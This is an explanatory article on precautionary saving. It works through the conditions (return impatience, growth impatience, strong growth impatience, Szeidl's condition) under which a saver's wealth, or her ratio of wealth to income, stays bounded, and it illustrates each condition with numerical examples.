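# When precautionary savers accumulate wealth without bound

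## The saving problem and what it means for wealth to be bounded

Precautionary saving is the saving people do because their future income is uncertain. A worker who might lose her job next year, for example, spends less today than she would if she were certain to earn the same average income. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman described wealth as an emergency reserve. Since the 1970s, economists have studied this behaviour mathematically as the income fluctuation problem, in which a person receives a random income each period, chooses how much to spend, and carries the rest forward at interest.

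Whether such a person's wealth stays bounded depends on how her patience compares with the return on wealth and with the growth of her income. For some combinations of the three, she builds a reserve worth a few months' pay and then stops adding to it. For others, she has the same worries but keeps accumulating, and her wealth eventually exceeds any given level. Stating the condition that separates these cases requires some notation.

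### From one period to the next

Let M stand for the saver's market resources, meaning her wealth plus her current income before she spends anything, and let C stand for what she spends. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, break the passage to the next period into small steps: unspent resources become capital, capital earns interest, and new income Y arrives on top. Put together, the steps give the budget equation:

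Mₜ₊₁ = R(Mₜ − Cₜ) + Yₜ₊₁

R is the gross return, so R = 1.04 means 4 percent interest. A saver with 100 who spends 60 carries 40 forward and starts the next period with 41.6 plus her income in that period.

Her income has a permanent part and a transitory part. Permanent income, P, is what she would earn in a year without temporary good or bad luck. It grows by a factor G on average, but each year a permanent shock ψ, such as a promotion or the collapse of a trade, also changes it for good. This shock is a random multiplier with mean 1, so next year's permanent income is Pₜ₊₁ = Gψₜ₊₁Pₜ. A transitory shock, such as a bonus or a spell of illness, raises or lowers income for a single year. Carroll and Shanker include a small probability that a year's income is zero.

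The saver plans over an infinite horizon. She chooses her spending to maximize the expected value of u(C₀) + βu(C₁) + β²u(C₂) + …, where u is the utility of one period's spending and β is the discount factor, the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's. A saver with a β closer to 1 is more patient.

The saver also faces a borrowing limit. The simplest version forbids debt, which is less restrictive than it looks. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, show that a problem with some other borrowing limit can be turned into one with no borrowing by redefining income as the change in the saver's available purchasing power. For example, if she may owe up to 30 at 4 percent interest, we can measure her wealth from −30 instead of zero and subtract 1.2, the annual interest on 30, from her income in each later year. Her choices stay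 the same, and the redefined problem contains no debt.

What characterises the best plan is the Euler equation, which links spending in neighbouring periods:

u′(Cₜ) = βR Eₜ[u′(Cₜ₊₁)]

Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of spending, and Eₜ is the expectation given what the saver knows in period t. If she saves one more unit today, she loses today's marginal utility. The unit grows to R units by next period, each worth next period's marginal utility, discounted by β. She would save more if the expected gain were larger than the loss and spend more if it were smaller, so the two are equal at her best choice. The exception is a saver who has hit her borrowing limit. She would like to move spending from next period to today but can't, so the left side is larger than the right.

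### Why risk raises saving

Most of the results need a specific utility function, usually constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(C) = C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with marginal utility C^(−γ). The parameter γ, relative risk aversion, determines how fast marginal utility falls as spending rises. At γ = 2, doubling spending cuts marginal utility to a quarter. Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, illustrates γ = 2 with a person who is indifferent between spending $66,666 for certain and an even chance of spending $50,000 or $100,000.

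With CRRA utility and no risk, the Euler equation implies that consumption changes each period by the factor (βR)^(1/γ). Carroll and Shanker call this the absolute patience factor and denote it by Þ (thorn). When βR is below 1, so is Þ, and a saver who faced no risk would plan to reduce her spending over time.

Risk changes the plan because marginal utility falls steeply as spending rises from low levels and more slowly at high ones. A loss therefore raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it. This property is called prudence, a term Carroll and Shanker take from Kimball (1990).

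An example with γ = 2 shows how strong the precautionary motive can be. If next year's spending is certain to be 1, its marginal utility is 1. If spending is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, marginal utility is either 4 or 0.44, with an average of 2.22. The risk more than doubles the right side of the Euler equation without changing average spending, and the saver restores equality by spending less now. For someone who spends 10 on average, the same risk of plus or minus 0.5 raises expected marginal utility by only three quarters of one percent, so a rich saver, though still prudent, has almost no reason to save more because of it.

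Quadratic utility, which economists long used, lacks this feature. Its marginal utility is a straight line, so equal gains and losses cancel exactly and income risk has no effect on saving. Carroll lists the drawbacks of this convenient form, including a "bliss point" beyond which more consumption makes a person worse off.

### The buffer stock

Carroll and Shanker's baseline calibration gives these quantities values that fit a working-age American household, with one year as the period.

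| Quantity | Symbol | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | β | 0.96 |
| Gross return | R | 1.04 |
| Relative risk aversion | γ | 2 |
| Income growth factor | G | 1.03 |
| Standard deviation of the log permanent shock | σ_ψ | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the log transitory shock | σ_θ | 0.1 |
| Probability of a year with zero income | ℘ | 0.005 |

The values for income growth, the zero-income probability and the sizes of the shocks come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. The other three values are conventional. Patience times the return, βR, is 0.9984, and Þ is 0.9992. Both are very close to 1, and raising the interest rate from 4 to 4.2 percent would push βR above 1.

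When this saver is rich, her wage is a small part of what she lives on, so wage risk hardly matters and she behaves much as she would without it. She would let her spending fall by 0.08 percent a year while her income grows by 3 percent a year. To do this, she draws on her wealth to spend more than her income now, so her resources fall relative to her income.

When she is poor, her need for protection outweighs her wish to spend. If she spent everything this year and had no income next year, she would have nothing to consume, and CRRA utility with γ above 1 is minus infinity at zero consumption. She will therefore always keep something back, even if a bank would lend to her. At some intermediate level of wealth the two motives balance, and that level is her target. Carroll describes this as a tug-of-war between impatience and prudence. Economists call the behaviour buffer-stock saving, a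 term Angus Deaton introduced in 1991.

The target can be small. Carroll simulated many such savers in a simpler model with no permanent shocks and larger transitory shocks to compensate. Their wealth averaged 0.43 of a year's permanent income, or about five months' pay. The average rose to 0.52 with income growth of 2 percent and to 2.26 with no growth. Over the same range, the marginal propensity to consume, the share of one extra unit of resources that people spend now, fell from 0.33 to 0.06. Removing growth makes a saver effectively more patient because she has no higher future income to spend in advance. At zero growth, she is only just impatient enough to have a target (the exact condition compares Þ with G).

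Actual households only partly resemble the simulated ones. Carroll found that American households headed by someone aged 25 to 50 in 1995, excluding the self-employed, had median non-housing wealth of 0.29 times annual income, somewhat below the model's 0.40. The mean was 1.02, more than double the model's mean, so some households hold far more than this sort of buffer.

Borrowing limits matter less than one might expect. When Carroll let savers with a guaranteed minimum income borrow up to 0.3 of a year's income, their average wealth fell by almost exactly 0.3, from 0.28 to −0.03, because they kept the same buffer above the new, lower limit. Their marginal propensity to consume did not change.

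### Four things that "bounded" can mean

A statement that a saver's wealth is bounded, or that it is not, may refer to any of four quite different situations.

The buffer-stock literature is mostly about the ratio of market resources to permanent income, m = M/P. Dividing the budget equation by permanent income, and writing c for C/P and ξ for the transitory shock, gives

mₜ₊₁ = (R/(Gψₜ₊₁))(mₜ − cₜ) + ξₜ₊₁

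so that income growth shrinks the ratio in the same way that interest enlarges it. For Carroll and Shanker a target is a value of m at which the expected ratio next period equals the ratio now, with the ratio expected to rise from anywhere below it and to fall from anywhere above. Say the target is 1.4 and a windfall has lifted the saver to 1.8. If half the gap closes each year, the ratio goes 1.8, 1.6, 1.5, 1.45 and so on towards 1.4. Bad luck may knock it off course again at any time, but the pull back is always there.

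A much stronger claim is that the level of wealth never passes some fixed ceiling. Suppose a saver's income does not grow and is never above 1.5, and she follows the crude rule of carrying half her resources forward each year. With 4% interest, her resources next year are 0.52 times this year's plus income. If she starts from 1 and draws the highest income every year, she has 2.02, then 2.55, then 2.83, then 2.97. Her resources approach 3.125, where interest and new income just replace what she spends, and they can never exceed it, however lucky she is. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2019) observe in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* that the usual condition for stability is βR below 1 for a saver who chooses optimally and earns a safe return. This condition does not suffice for every utility function.

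Wealth can also be stable without an upper bound. Ma and colleagues study savers whose returns are random, so a long enough run of good returns can raise a household's wealth above any level. Under suitable conditions, there is still a stationary distribution, a probability distribution of wealth that stays the same from one period to the next. Suppose a saver carries forward 90 percent of her resources, earns an income of 1 each year, and has a gross return of either 1.3 or 0.8 with equal chances. Before income, good years multiply her resources by 1.17 and bad years by 0.72. If she starts with 10, ten good years in a row take her to about 70, and ten bad years then bring her down to about 6. A long enough good streak would take her past a million, but such streaks are rare enough that the share of time she spends above any given level settles to a fixed number, which is smaller for higher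 levels.

The share of households with wealth above x often follows a power law, or Pareto tail, when x is very large. It is then roughly proportional to x^(−α) and never reaches zero. Hu (2026), in *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, estimates α from household surveys at about 1.6 in Germany and Italy and 2.1 in Australia and the Netherlands. If α is 1.6, about 2.5 percent of the households above a high threshold have more than ten times that amount, and about 6 in 10,000 have more than a hundred times. These estimates measure the thickness of the tail, but a survey of a single year cannot show that the distribution is stationary, meaning that it reproduces itself over time.

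The remaining case is divergence, which means that, with probability one, wealth eventually stays above any given level for good. The wealth of the saver with random returns, by contrast, always comes back down. For example, a saver might earn a steady 4 percent return, receive an income of at least 0.5 each year, and carry forward 99 percent of her resources. Her resources grow by almost 3 percent a year before any income arrives, so they diverge whatever her wages turn out to be. Starting from 10, she has at least 480 after a century, even if every year brings the lowest income. Her saving rule is only an illustration, but the wealth of optimal savers can diverge too. Chamberlain and Wilson proved that consumption grows without bound with probability one when income is sufficiently random and the long-run return at least offsets discounting (βR ≥ 1 in the simplest case). Wealth must then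 also grow without bound to fund that consumption.

These situations are not mutually exclusive, and the most common confusion is between the ratio of wealth to income and the level of wealth. If the saver with the target of 1.4 has permanent income that starts at 100 and grows by a steady 3 percent a year, her resources fall after the windfall from 180 to about 158 in the third year. They then rise to 285 by year 24 and about 2,690 by year 100, and eventually pass every fixed level. Her ratio settles at its target, but the level of her wealth has no bound. Permanent shocks of the baseline size do not make the level bounded, since the logarithm of permanent income still drifts upward by about 0.025 a year. The reverse can also happen. If a saver's income shrinks by 3 percent a year while her wealth stays fixed at one year's starting income, the level of her wealth is bounded, but her ratio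 of wealth to income reaches 21 after a century and keeps rising.

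## Return impatience and whether the saver consumes at all

Some savers are so patient, given the return they earn, that they always gain by delaying their spending another year. If they keep delaying, they never consume anything, and it makes little sense to ask where their wealth settles. Carroll and Shanker's return impatience condition, Þ/R < 1, normally rules this out. The condition is weak, and a saver who meets it can still accumulate wealth without bound.

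### What a growing plan costs

The growth factor Þ comes from the Euler equation, which without risk and with CRRA utility reads

Cₜ^(−γ) = βR Cₜ₊₁^(−γ)

Multiplying both sides by Cₜ₊₁^γ Cₜ^γ and rearranging gives (Cₜ₊₁/Cₜ)^γ = βR, so consumption grows each year by the factor

Cₜ₊₁/Cₜ = (βR)^(1/γ) = Þ

The exponent 1/γ strongly affects how fast the saver wants her consumption to grow. For a saver with β = 0.98 and R = 1.04, βR is 1.0192. If her γ is 2, she wants her consumption to grow by 0.96 percent a year. With a γ of 10, she dislikes uneven consumption so much that she chooses growth of only 0.19 percent, and with a γ of 0.5 she chooses 3.9 percent.

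To spend a given sum n years from now, she must set aside that sum divided by Rⁿ today. A plan that starts at C and grows by Þ therefore costs

C(1 + Þ/R + (Þ/R)² + …)

If Þ/R is below 1, the series adds up to C/(1 − Þ/R), and a saver who lives only on her wealth can spend the share 1 − Þ/R of it each year. If Þ/R is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, so no fortune could fund even a plan that starts with one cent. *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, states the condition as a requirement that desired consumption growth be less than the interest rate.

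Most savers also earn wages, and without risk the present value of their future wages, called human wealth, counts as wealth too. When permanent income P grows by the factor G, human wealth including this year's income is P(1 + G/R + (G/R)² + …), which equals P/(1 − G/R) if G is below R. For Carroll and Shanker's baseline household, with 3 percent income growth and 4 percent interest, this is 104 times this year's income. Without risk or a borrowing limit, the household would spend 3.9 percent of that sum in the first year, about four times its income, and borrow the difference.

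If G is at least R, human wealth is infinite, and an unconstrained saver who faces no risk would want to borrow without limit. Her problem is then degenerate, which in Carroll and Shanker's usage means that consumption at every level of wealth tends to infinity or to zero as the planning horizon lengthens. It tends to infinity when human wealth is infinite and return impatience holds, and to zero when human wealth is finite and return impatience fails.

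### The share that a rich saver spends

With income risk, consumption has no such simple formula, but the marginal propensity to consume of a very rich saver does. We can derive it by working backwards from the last year of life. Let κₙ be the share of resources that a very rich saver spends when n years remain after the current one. She spends everything in her last year, so κ₀ = 1.

Now consider a saver with n years left and very large resources M. She spends κₙM and carries (1 − κₙ)M forward, which grows to R(1 − κₙ)M. Next year's income comes on top, but it is negligible beside a large enough fortune. Carroll and Shanker make this step exact by dividing everything by M and letting M go to infinity, which removes income and its risk from the equation. She will spend the share κₙ₋₁ of what she has next year, so the Euler equation becomes

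(κₙM)^(−γ) = βR (κₙ₋₁R(1 − κₙ)M)^(−γ)

M cancels. Taking roots gives Þκₙ = κₙ₋₁R(1 − κₙ), and dividing by Rκₙκₙ₋₁ leads to the recursion

1/κₙ = 1 + (Þ/R)(1/κₙ₋₁)

Starting from κ₀ = 1, we get 1/κ₁ = 1 + Þ/R, then 1/κ₂ = 1 + Þ/R + (Þ/R)², and so on. This is the same series that gave the cost of a growing plan. When Þ/R is below 1, κₙ stays above 1 − Þ/R and falls towards it as the horizon lengthens. When Þ/R is 1 or more, the series grows without limit and κₙ falls towards zero.

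At the baseline values, Þ/R is 0.961. A rich saver spends 51 percent of her resources this year if she has one more year to live, 11 percent if she has ten, and 4.5 percent if she has fifty. As the horizon lengthens, the share approaches 3.9 percent. Johns Hopkins University's *The Envelope Condition and the Perfect Foresight CRRA Model* plots the share for the same parameters over a fifty-year life, and it rises sharply only near the end.

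For a saver with β = 0.99, γ = 0.5 and the same 4 percent return, Þ/R is 1.019. With fifty years left, she spends 1.2 percent of her wealth this year; with a hundred, 0.33 percent; and with three hundred, 0.006 percent. Because Þ/R is above 1, she sets aside more in present value for each year than for the one before, so the share she spends now falls toward zero as her remaining life lengthens.

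### A positive share does not keep wealth down

A saver can spend a fixed share of her wealth every year and still get richer. Suppose she has no labor income, spends a share 1 − Þ/R of her wealth each year, and earns a gross return of R on the rest. Her wealth is then multiplied by R × Þ/R = Þ each year, which is also the factor by which she wants her consumption to grow. If 1 < Þ < R, she consumes every year and her wealth grows without bound.

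With β = 0.98, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, a saver who starts with 100 spends 2.93 in the first year and has 100.96 at the end of it. After a century she has about 259. If γ is 0.5 instead, she barely meets the return impatience condition. She spends 0.12 in the first year and has about 4,500 after a century.

The lecture notes compare such spending with the sustainable share, (R − 1)/R, which leaves wealth unchanged from one year to the next and equals 3.85 percent at 4 percent interest. Since this share can be written as 1 − 1/R, the saver spends more than it when Þ is below 1 and less when Þ is above 1. Return impatience ensures only that her share is above zero. Without labor income, her wealth stays bounded only if she spends at least the sustainable share, a much stricter condition that is equivalent to βR ≤ 1.

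### How patient is too patient

The condition translates into a limit on the discount factor. Þ/R is below 1 when (βR)^(1/γ) is below R. Raising both sides to the power γ and dividing by R gives

β < R^(γ−1)

Return impatience requires β < R^(γ−1). With a positive return, this limit is above 1 when γ is above 1 and exactly 1 when γ = 1. In both cases, every saver with β below 1 meets the condition and still consumes when rich. When γ is below 1, the limit is also below 1, so a patient enough saver can fail the condition even with β below 1. With γ = 0.5 and R = 1.04, for example, the limit is 1.04^(−0.5), or about 0.981.

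What goes wrong above the limit is easiest to see with an extreme plan. A saver with γ = 0.5 gets utility 2√C from spending C. Suppose she has 100, waits n years, and then spends everything at once. The utility of that year, discounted to today, is

0.99ⁿ × 2√(100 × 1.04ⁿ) = 20 × 1.0096ⁿ

if β is 0.99. Each further year of waiting raises the value by almost 1 percent, so for any date she might choose there is a better one. If she waits forever she gets nothing, which is the worst plan available. At β = 0.97 the factor is 0.989, and waiting no longer pays. A wage doesn't rescue the patient saver, because she could still follow the same plan with her initial wealth.

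*A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (Ma and Toda, 2020) proves the general result for savers without labor income. For any γ other than 1, a solution with finite lifetime utility exists if and only if βR^(1−γ) is below 1. This condition is equivalent to return impatience, since βR^(1−γ) equals (Þ/R)^γ.

The parameter γ has this effect because a higher return pulls a saver in two directions. Write r for the interest rate, R − 1, and δ for the rate at which she discounts the future, so that β = 1/(1 + δ). For small rates, the lecture notes approximate the share she spends as

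κ ≈ r − (r − δ)/γ

The first r is the income effect: each unit of wealth pays more, so she can afford to spend more of it. The r inside the brackets is the substitution effect: waiting earns more, so she shifts spending to later years. How far she shifts it depends on 1/γ, her willingness to let consumption vary over time. (For a saver with wages, a higher return also lowers the present value of those wages, but this hardly affects someone who lives on a fortune.)

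The exact shares for a saver with β = 0.96 show the two effects at work.

| Gross return | Share spent, γ = 0.5 | Share spent, γ = 1 | Share spent, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1.04 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 1.08 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 1.10 | 0 | 4.0% | 6.6% |

At γ = 1 the income and substitution effects cancel, and she spends a share 1 − β whatever the return. At γ = 2 the income effect is stronger, so better returns make her spend a larger share. At γ = 0.5 the substitution effect is stronger, and a return of 10 percent is enough to make her put off all her spending, even with an ordinary discount factor. The zero in the table is the limit as the horizon lengthens, because no optimal infinite-horizon plan exists in that case.

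### What a chance of zero income changes

Carroll and Shanker prove that, with γ above 1, income risk allows a looser condition, even though risk makes people save more. The condition is looser because there is a small probability ℘ of a year without income.

Consider their saver when she has almost nothing. If she earns a normal income next year, her marginal utility then will be moderate. If she earns nothing, she will have to live on whatever she kept back, and her marginal utility will be enormous. As her resources approach zero, the bad outcome outweighs everything else in the Euler equation, even though it is unlikely. She therefore behaves like a saver without labor income whose discount factor is ℘β instead of β. Replacing β in the earlier derivation gives her limiting marginal propensity to consume:

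1 − ℘^(1/γ)Þ/R

At the baseline values, a nearly destitute saver spends 93 percent of what she has and keeps the rest in case she has a year without income. The share spent falls as resources rise, approaching 3.9 percent for the richest savers.

Weak return impatience requires ℘^(1/γ)Þ/R to be below 1, where ℘ is the probability of zero labor income. This condition keeps the share of resources that the poorest savers spend from shrinking to zero as the horizon lengthens. If ℘ is 1, the saver never has labor income and the condition is identical to ordinary return impatience. For realistic probabilities, it almost never fails. In Carroll and Shanker's example, with γ = 2, β = 0.96 and a 10 percent chance of zero income, savings would have to lose more than 90 percent of their value every year for the condition to fail.

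The possibility of zero income also keeps consumption finite when human wealth, the present value of expected wages, is infinite. Suppose wages grow by 3 percent a year and the interest rate is 2 percent. A saver with no income risk and no borrowing limit would try to borrow an unlimited amount, but a saver who might earn nothing next year never borrows. A legal ban on borrowing also keeps consumption finite for a saver without risk. As ℘, the probability of zero income, goes to zero, the behaviour of Carroll and Shanker's saver approaches that of someone who faces such a ban.

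### Living on income alone

Weak return impatience isn't sufficient by itself. Carroll and Shanker's existence theorem has a second assumption, finite value of autarky, where autarky means spending exactly one's permanent income every year. Permanent income changes by the factor Gψ from one year to the next, and CRRA utility changes by that factor to the power 1 − γ. Expected lifetime utility under autarky is therefore

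u(P)(1 + x + x² + …), with x = βG^(1−γ)E[ψ^(1−γ)]

and it is finite if x is below 1. The baseline value is 0.94. Since γ is above 1, utility is negative, and income growth helps by bringing later years closer to zero. Permanent shocks hurt, because a loss of income lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it. If the baseline household's income shrank by 5 percent a year instead of growing, x would be about 1.02. The distant future would then become worse faster than the household discounts it, and the value of autarky would be minus infinity.

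A saver with some wealth can spend her income and a little more, so she can do better than autarky. If autarky has a finite value, then the value of her best plan can't be minus infinity. A finite value of autarky and weak return impatience together guarantee a limiting plan in which she consumes a positive, finite amount whenever she has any resources.

Ordinary return impatience does not appear in the theorem, so it can fail while a solution exists. But it cannot fail together with growth impatience, the condition that Þ is below G, which matters mainly for the ratio of wealth to income. Carroll and Shanker prove that if both fail, the value of autarky is infinite. The proof is short. By the definition of Þ, βR equals Þ^γ, so β = Þ^γ/R. Substituting this for β gives

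βG^(1−γ) = Þ^γ G^(1−γ)/R = (Þ/R)(Þ/G)^(γ−1)

If return impatience and growth impatience both fail, Þ/R and Þ/G are each at least 1. Since γ − 1 is positive, (Þ/G)^(γ−1) is also at least 1, and so is its product with Þ/R. Multiplying this product by E[ψ^(1−γ)] gives x. That expectation is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, because ψ has mean 1 and ψ^(1−γ) is convex for γ above 1. So x is at least 1, the series has no finite sum, and the value of autarky is minus infinity.

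### A solution without return impatience

This leaves the case in which return impatience fails but autarky has a finite value. Growth impatience must then hold, so Þ is at least R and below G. Income therefore grows faster than the interest rate, and human wealth is infinite. Without risk or a borrowing limit, the saver would consume a vanishing share of infinite wealth. Because that share falls more slowly than human wealth rises, her consumption would tend to infinity. A borrowing limit, or the chance of zero income, prevents this by keeping her from spending her human wealth in advance. She still knows that more income will arrive, so she has no reason to consume nothing today. Her consumption is therefore positive and finite, while her marginal propensity to consume tends to zero as she gets richer.

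With γ above 1 and β below 1, this can happen only if R is below 1, so savings lose value every year. Ma and Toda reach the same conclusion for fixed returns whenever βR is below 1. They call such a return unrealistic, but find that risky returns can produce a zero limit much more easily. Carroll and Shanker illustrate the case with a riskless saver who has β = 1, R = 0.98, γ = 2 and income shrinking by 1 percent a year. If she cannot borrow, her consumption function is well behaved, but x is 1.01, so autarky does not have a finite value.

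The condition holds, for example, when β = 0.99, R = 0.95, γ = 2, and the saver has a constant income of 1, faces no risk and cannot borrow. Then Þ is 0.970, Þ/R is 1.02 and x is 0.99. The saver's consumption falls by 3 percent a year until her savings run out, after which she lives on her income. Carroll and Shanker work backwards from that date to find her exact position at any earlier time.

| Years until savings run out | Resources | Consumption | Share spent |
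|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.36 | 42% |
| 50 | 174 | 4.63 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 3,886 | 21.5 | 0.55% |

The richest saver in the table carries forward more than 99 percent of her resources, but those savings lose 5 percent a year and are gone after a century.

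## Growth impatience and whether wealth has a target relative to income

Return impatience makes a rich saver spend something every year, but whether her wealth keeps pace with her income depends on how Þ compares with income growth, G. A saver is growth impatient if Þ/G is below 1, meaning she wants her consumption to grow more slowly than her income does on average.

For someone with no wealth and no income risk, growth impatience amounts to a wish to borrow. Suppose she spends her whole income P this year and her whole income GP next year. One more unit of spending now gives her marginal utility P^(−γ). If she saved the unit instead, it would be worth βR(GP)^(−γ) to her. Spending it is better, and she would gladly borrow to spend more, if

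1 > βRG^(−γ)

Multiplying by G^γ and taking roots turns this into G > Þ. A growth-impatient saver therefore wants to spend part of next year's raise this year. Carroll and Shanker show that if she has some wealth, cannot borrow and faces no income risk, she spends all of her wealth and then lives on her income. With income risk, she stops drawing down her wealth when it reaches her target.

For the baseline household, Þ/G is 0.970. If this household were very rich, its wealth would fall by about 3 percent a year relative to its income.

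### Three averages of the same shock

Permanent shocks complicate the comparison, because income sometimes falls. A very rich saver's resources change by the factor Þ each year, since her wages are too small to matter. Her permanent income changes by the factor Gψ. The ratio of the two therefore follows

mₜ₊₁ ≈ (Þ/(Gψₜ₊₁)) mₜ

Because ψ is in the denominator, a bad shock raises the ratio by more than an equally large good shock lowers it. Suppose ψ is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, which is about the size of the baseline shocks, and the saver has 1,000 times her permanent income. Next year her ratio is 882 after the good shock and 1,078 after the bad one. The average is 980, compared with 970 without shocks.

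Whether wealth falls relative to income thus depends on how we average over the shock. Carroll and Shanker use two averages, which give growth impatience and a stricter condition they call strong growth impatience. In 2013, the economist Adam Szeidl published a condition that uses the average of the logarithm and lies between these two.

| Condition | Requirement | What it secures | Baseline factor |
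|---|---|---|---|
| Growth impatience | Þ/G < 1 | Balanced growth in the aggregate | 0.970 |
| Szeidl's condition | log(Þ/G) < E[log ψ] | A stationary distribution of the ratio | 0.975 |
| Strong growth impatience | (Þ/G)E[1/ψ] < 1 | A target ratio for the individual | 0.980 |

Each condition holds when the factor in the last column is below 1. (For Szeidl's condition, the factor is Þ/G divided by the exponential of E[log ψ].)

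Each condition in the table requires Þ/G to be smaller than some mean of ψ. Growth impatience uses the ordinary mean, which is 1. Szeidl's condition uses the geometric mean, and strong growth impatience uses the harmonic mean, 1/E[1/ψ]. The harmonic mean of positive numbers is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the ordinary mean, so strong growth impatience implies Szeidl's condition, which implies growth impatience. If the permanent shocks are lognormal with standard deviation σ_ψ, the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means are 1, exp(−σ_ψ²/2) and exp(−σ_ψ²). At the baseline σ_ψ of 0.1, they are 1, 0.995 and 0.990, so it hardly matters which condition is used. Without permanent shocks, all three means are 1 and the conditions are identical.

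### Why there is exactly one target

Carroll and Shanker prove that a saver has a target ratio if strong growth impatience holds along with the two conditions that guarantee a solution, weak return impatience and a finite value of autarky. The proof follows the expected ratio next year as her current ratio m goes from almost nothing to very large. Averaging the budget equation over next year's shocks gives

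E[mₜ₊₁] = (R/G)E[1/ψ](m − c(m)) + 1

where the 1 is next year's average income, measured in units of permanent income.

When m is close to zero, she has almost nothing to carry forward, but she still expects an income of 1. Her expected ratio next year is therefore at least 1/m times her current one. If her resources are a tenth of a year's income, for example, she expects at least ten times as much next year, and the multiple grows without limit as m approaches zero.

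When m is very large, the added income no longer matters, and she carries forward a share Þ/R of her resources. The expected ratio divided by the current one then tends to

(R/G)E[1/ψ] × Þ/R = (Þ/G)E[1/ψ]

This is the strong growth impatience factor. At the baseline it is 0.980, so a very rich saver expects her ratio to fall by 2 percent a year.

Consumption changes continuously with m, so the expected growth factor does too. The factor is above 1 for small m and below 1 for large m, so it must equal 1 at some m in between.

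There is only one crossing. The consumption function is concave, so the share a saver spends of each extra unit of resources falls as she gets richer, but it never falls below the limiting share 1 − Þ/R. An extra unit therefore adds at most Þ/R to what she carries forward and at most (Þ/G)E[1/ψ], which is less than one, to her expected ratio next year. The expected ratio minus the current ratio falls as m rises, so it passes through zero only once. She expects her ratio to rise when it is below the crossing and to fall when it is above.

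If ordinary return impatience fails, the limiting share spent is zero, and an extra unit of resources may add almost a full unit to savings. The argument still works because R is no greater than Þ, so (R/G)E[1/ψ] is no greater than the strong growth impatience factor and again stays below 1.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the target. The saver always carries forward at most a share Þ/R of her resources, so at the baseline her expected ratio next period is at most 0.980m + 1. The target can't exceed the value of m at which the two are equal, about 50 years' income. In Carroll and Shanker's calculations the target is below 2, because savers with modest wealth spend a far larger share of it than the very rich do. The ceiling rises steeply as the factor approaches 1, reaching 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

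Strong growth impatience is also close to necessary for a target to exist. If its factor is above 1, a rich enough saver expects her ratio of wealth to income to rise further, so she does not expect to fall back toward any one ratio from every higher level.

### A target for the level of resources

A saver may also ask when the level of her resources, rather than the ratio, will grow in line with her income. Weighting next year's ratio by ψ answers this, because it cancels the shock in the denominator:

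E[ψₜ₊₁mₜ₊₁] = (R/G)(m − c(m)) + 1

This equation is the earlier one without E[1/ψ], so for large m the right side divided by m tends to Þ/G. The same proof then gives a single crossing under plain growth impatience. Carroll and Shanker call this point the pseudo-target. At ratios below it, the saver's resources grow on average by more than the factor G, and above it they grow by less.

The pseudo-target is never above the individual target. At the individual target, her expected ratio next year equals her ratio now, but high ratios tend to occur when her income has fallen, so they represent less money. Her resources in money terms therefore grow by slightly less than G on average. No single ratio makes income, resources and consumption all grow at the same expected rate. With baseline shocks, the two targets are almost the same.

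### What larger income shocks do

Carroll and Shanker give an example in which the pseudo-target exists but the individual target does not. They quadruple the variance of the permanent shocks, which doubles the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2. E[1/ψ] rises from 1.010 to 1.041, and the strong growth impatience factor rises from 0.980 to 1.010, above the threshold of 1. The individual target disappears because the saver now expects her ratio of wealth to income to rise at every level of wealth. The pseudo-target remains because Þ/G is still 0.970. Szeidl's condition also holds, with a factor of 0.990.

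The target disappears because of how the saver behaves at very high wealth, where income risk has almost no effect on saving. As her wealth grows, the share she spends approaches 1 − Þ/R, which doesn't depend on the size of the shocks. Carroll and Shanker therefore reject the explanation that the riskier income makes her too cautious ever to stop saving.

The possibility of a fall in income can raise the expected ratio even when resources shrink. Consider again the saver with 1,000 times her permanent income, but let the income shock ψ be 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Her resources still go from 1,000 to 999. Her ratio is now 808 after the good shock and 1,213 after the bad one. The average is 1,011, which is higher than last year's ratio only because her income might fall sharply.

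This average poorly describes what happens to most savers. A good year and a bad year together multiply the ratio by 0.808 × 1.213, or 0.980. Over a long period, most savers have about as many good years as bad ones, so their ratios fall by about 1 percent a year. If we ignore wages, after a century the median ratio has fallen to 37 percent of its starting value, while the mean has risen to 2.8 times that value. The mean rises because a small number of savers have unusually many bad years. Ten bad years in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 1,024, raise the ratio almost sevenfold.

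Szeidl's condition describes the typical path. For a rich saver, the logarithm of the ratio changes each year by log(Þ/G) − log ψ. Over many years the average of these changes converges to its expected value, so the ratio eventually falls if that value is negative and grows without bound if it is positive. Harmenberg (2021), in *Aggregating Heterogeneous-Agent Models with Permanent Income Shocks*, restates Szeidl's theorem as the result that the ratio has a stable stationary distribution if log Þ is below E[log(Gψ)] and has none if it is above.

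With the quadrupled variance, the ratio has a stationary distribution but no target. This is possible only because the average ratio is infinite. Every saver expects her ratio to rise, so a finite average would rise from one year to the next and the distribution would not be stationary. The median is finite, so typical households would not look unusual.

With the other baseline values unchanged, the individual target disappears once the standard deviation of the permanent shock exceeds about 0.174, and the stationary distribution also disappears once it exceeds about 0.246. At a standard deviation of 0.25, Szeidl's factor is 1.001, while Þ/G is still 0.970. The saver's problem still has a solution there because autarky has a finite value.

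All this assumes that the shocks are permanent. If income returned to its trend after a few years, long runs of bad shocks could not keep raising the ratio. Carroll and Shanker cite Crawley, Holm and Tretvoll, who used Norwegian registry data with millions of observations and found income shocks that were either permanent or too persistent to distinguish from permanent ones.

### Weighting savers by their income

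The economy as a whole can have a stable ratio of wealth to income even when individual ratios have no stationary distribution. The savers with the most extreme ratios have mostly lost their income, so they contribute little to the total.

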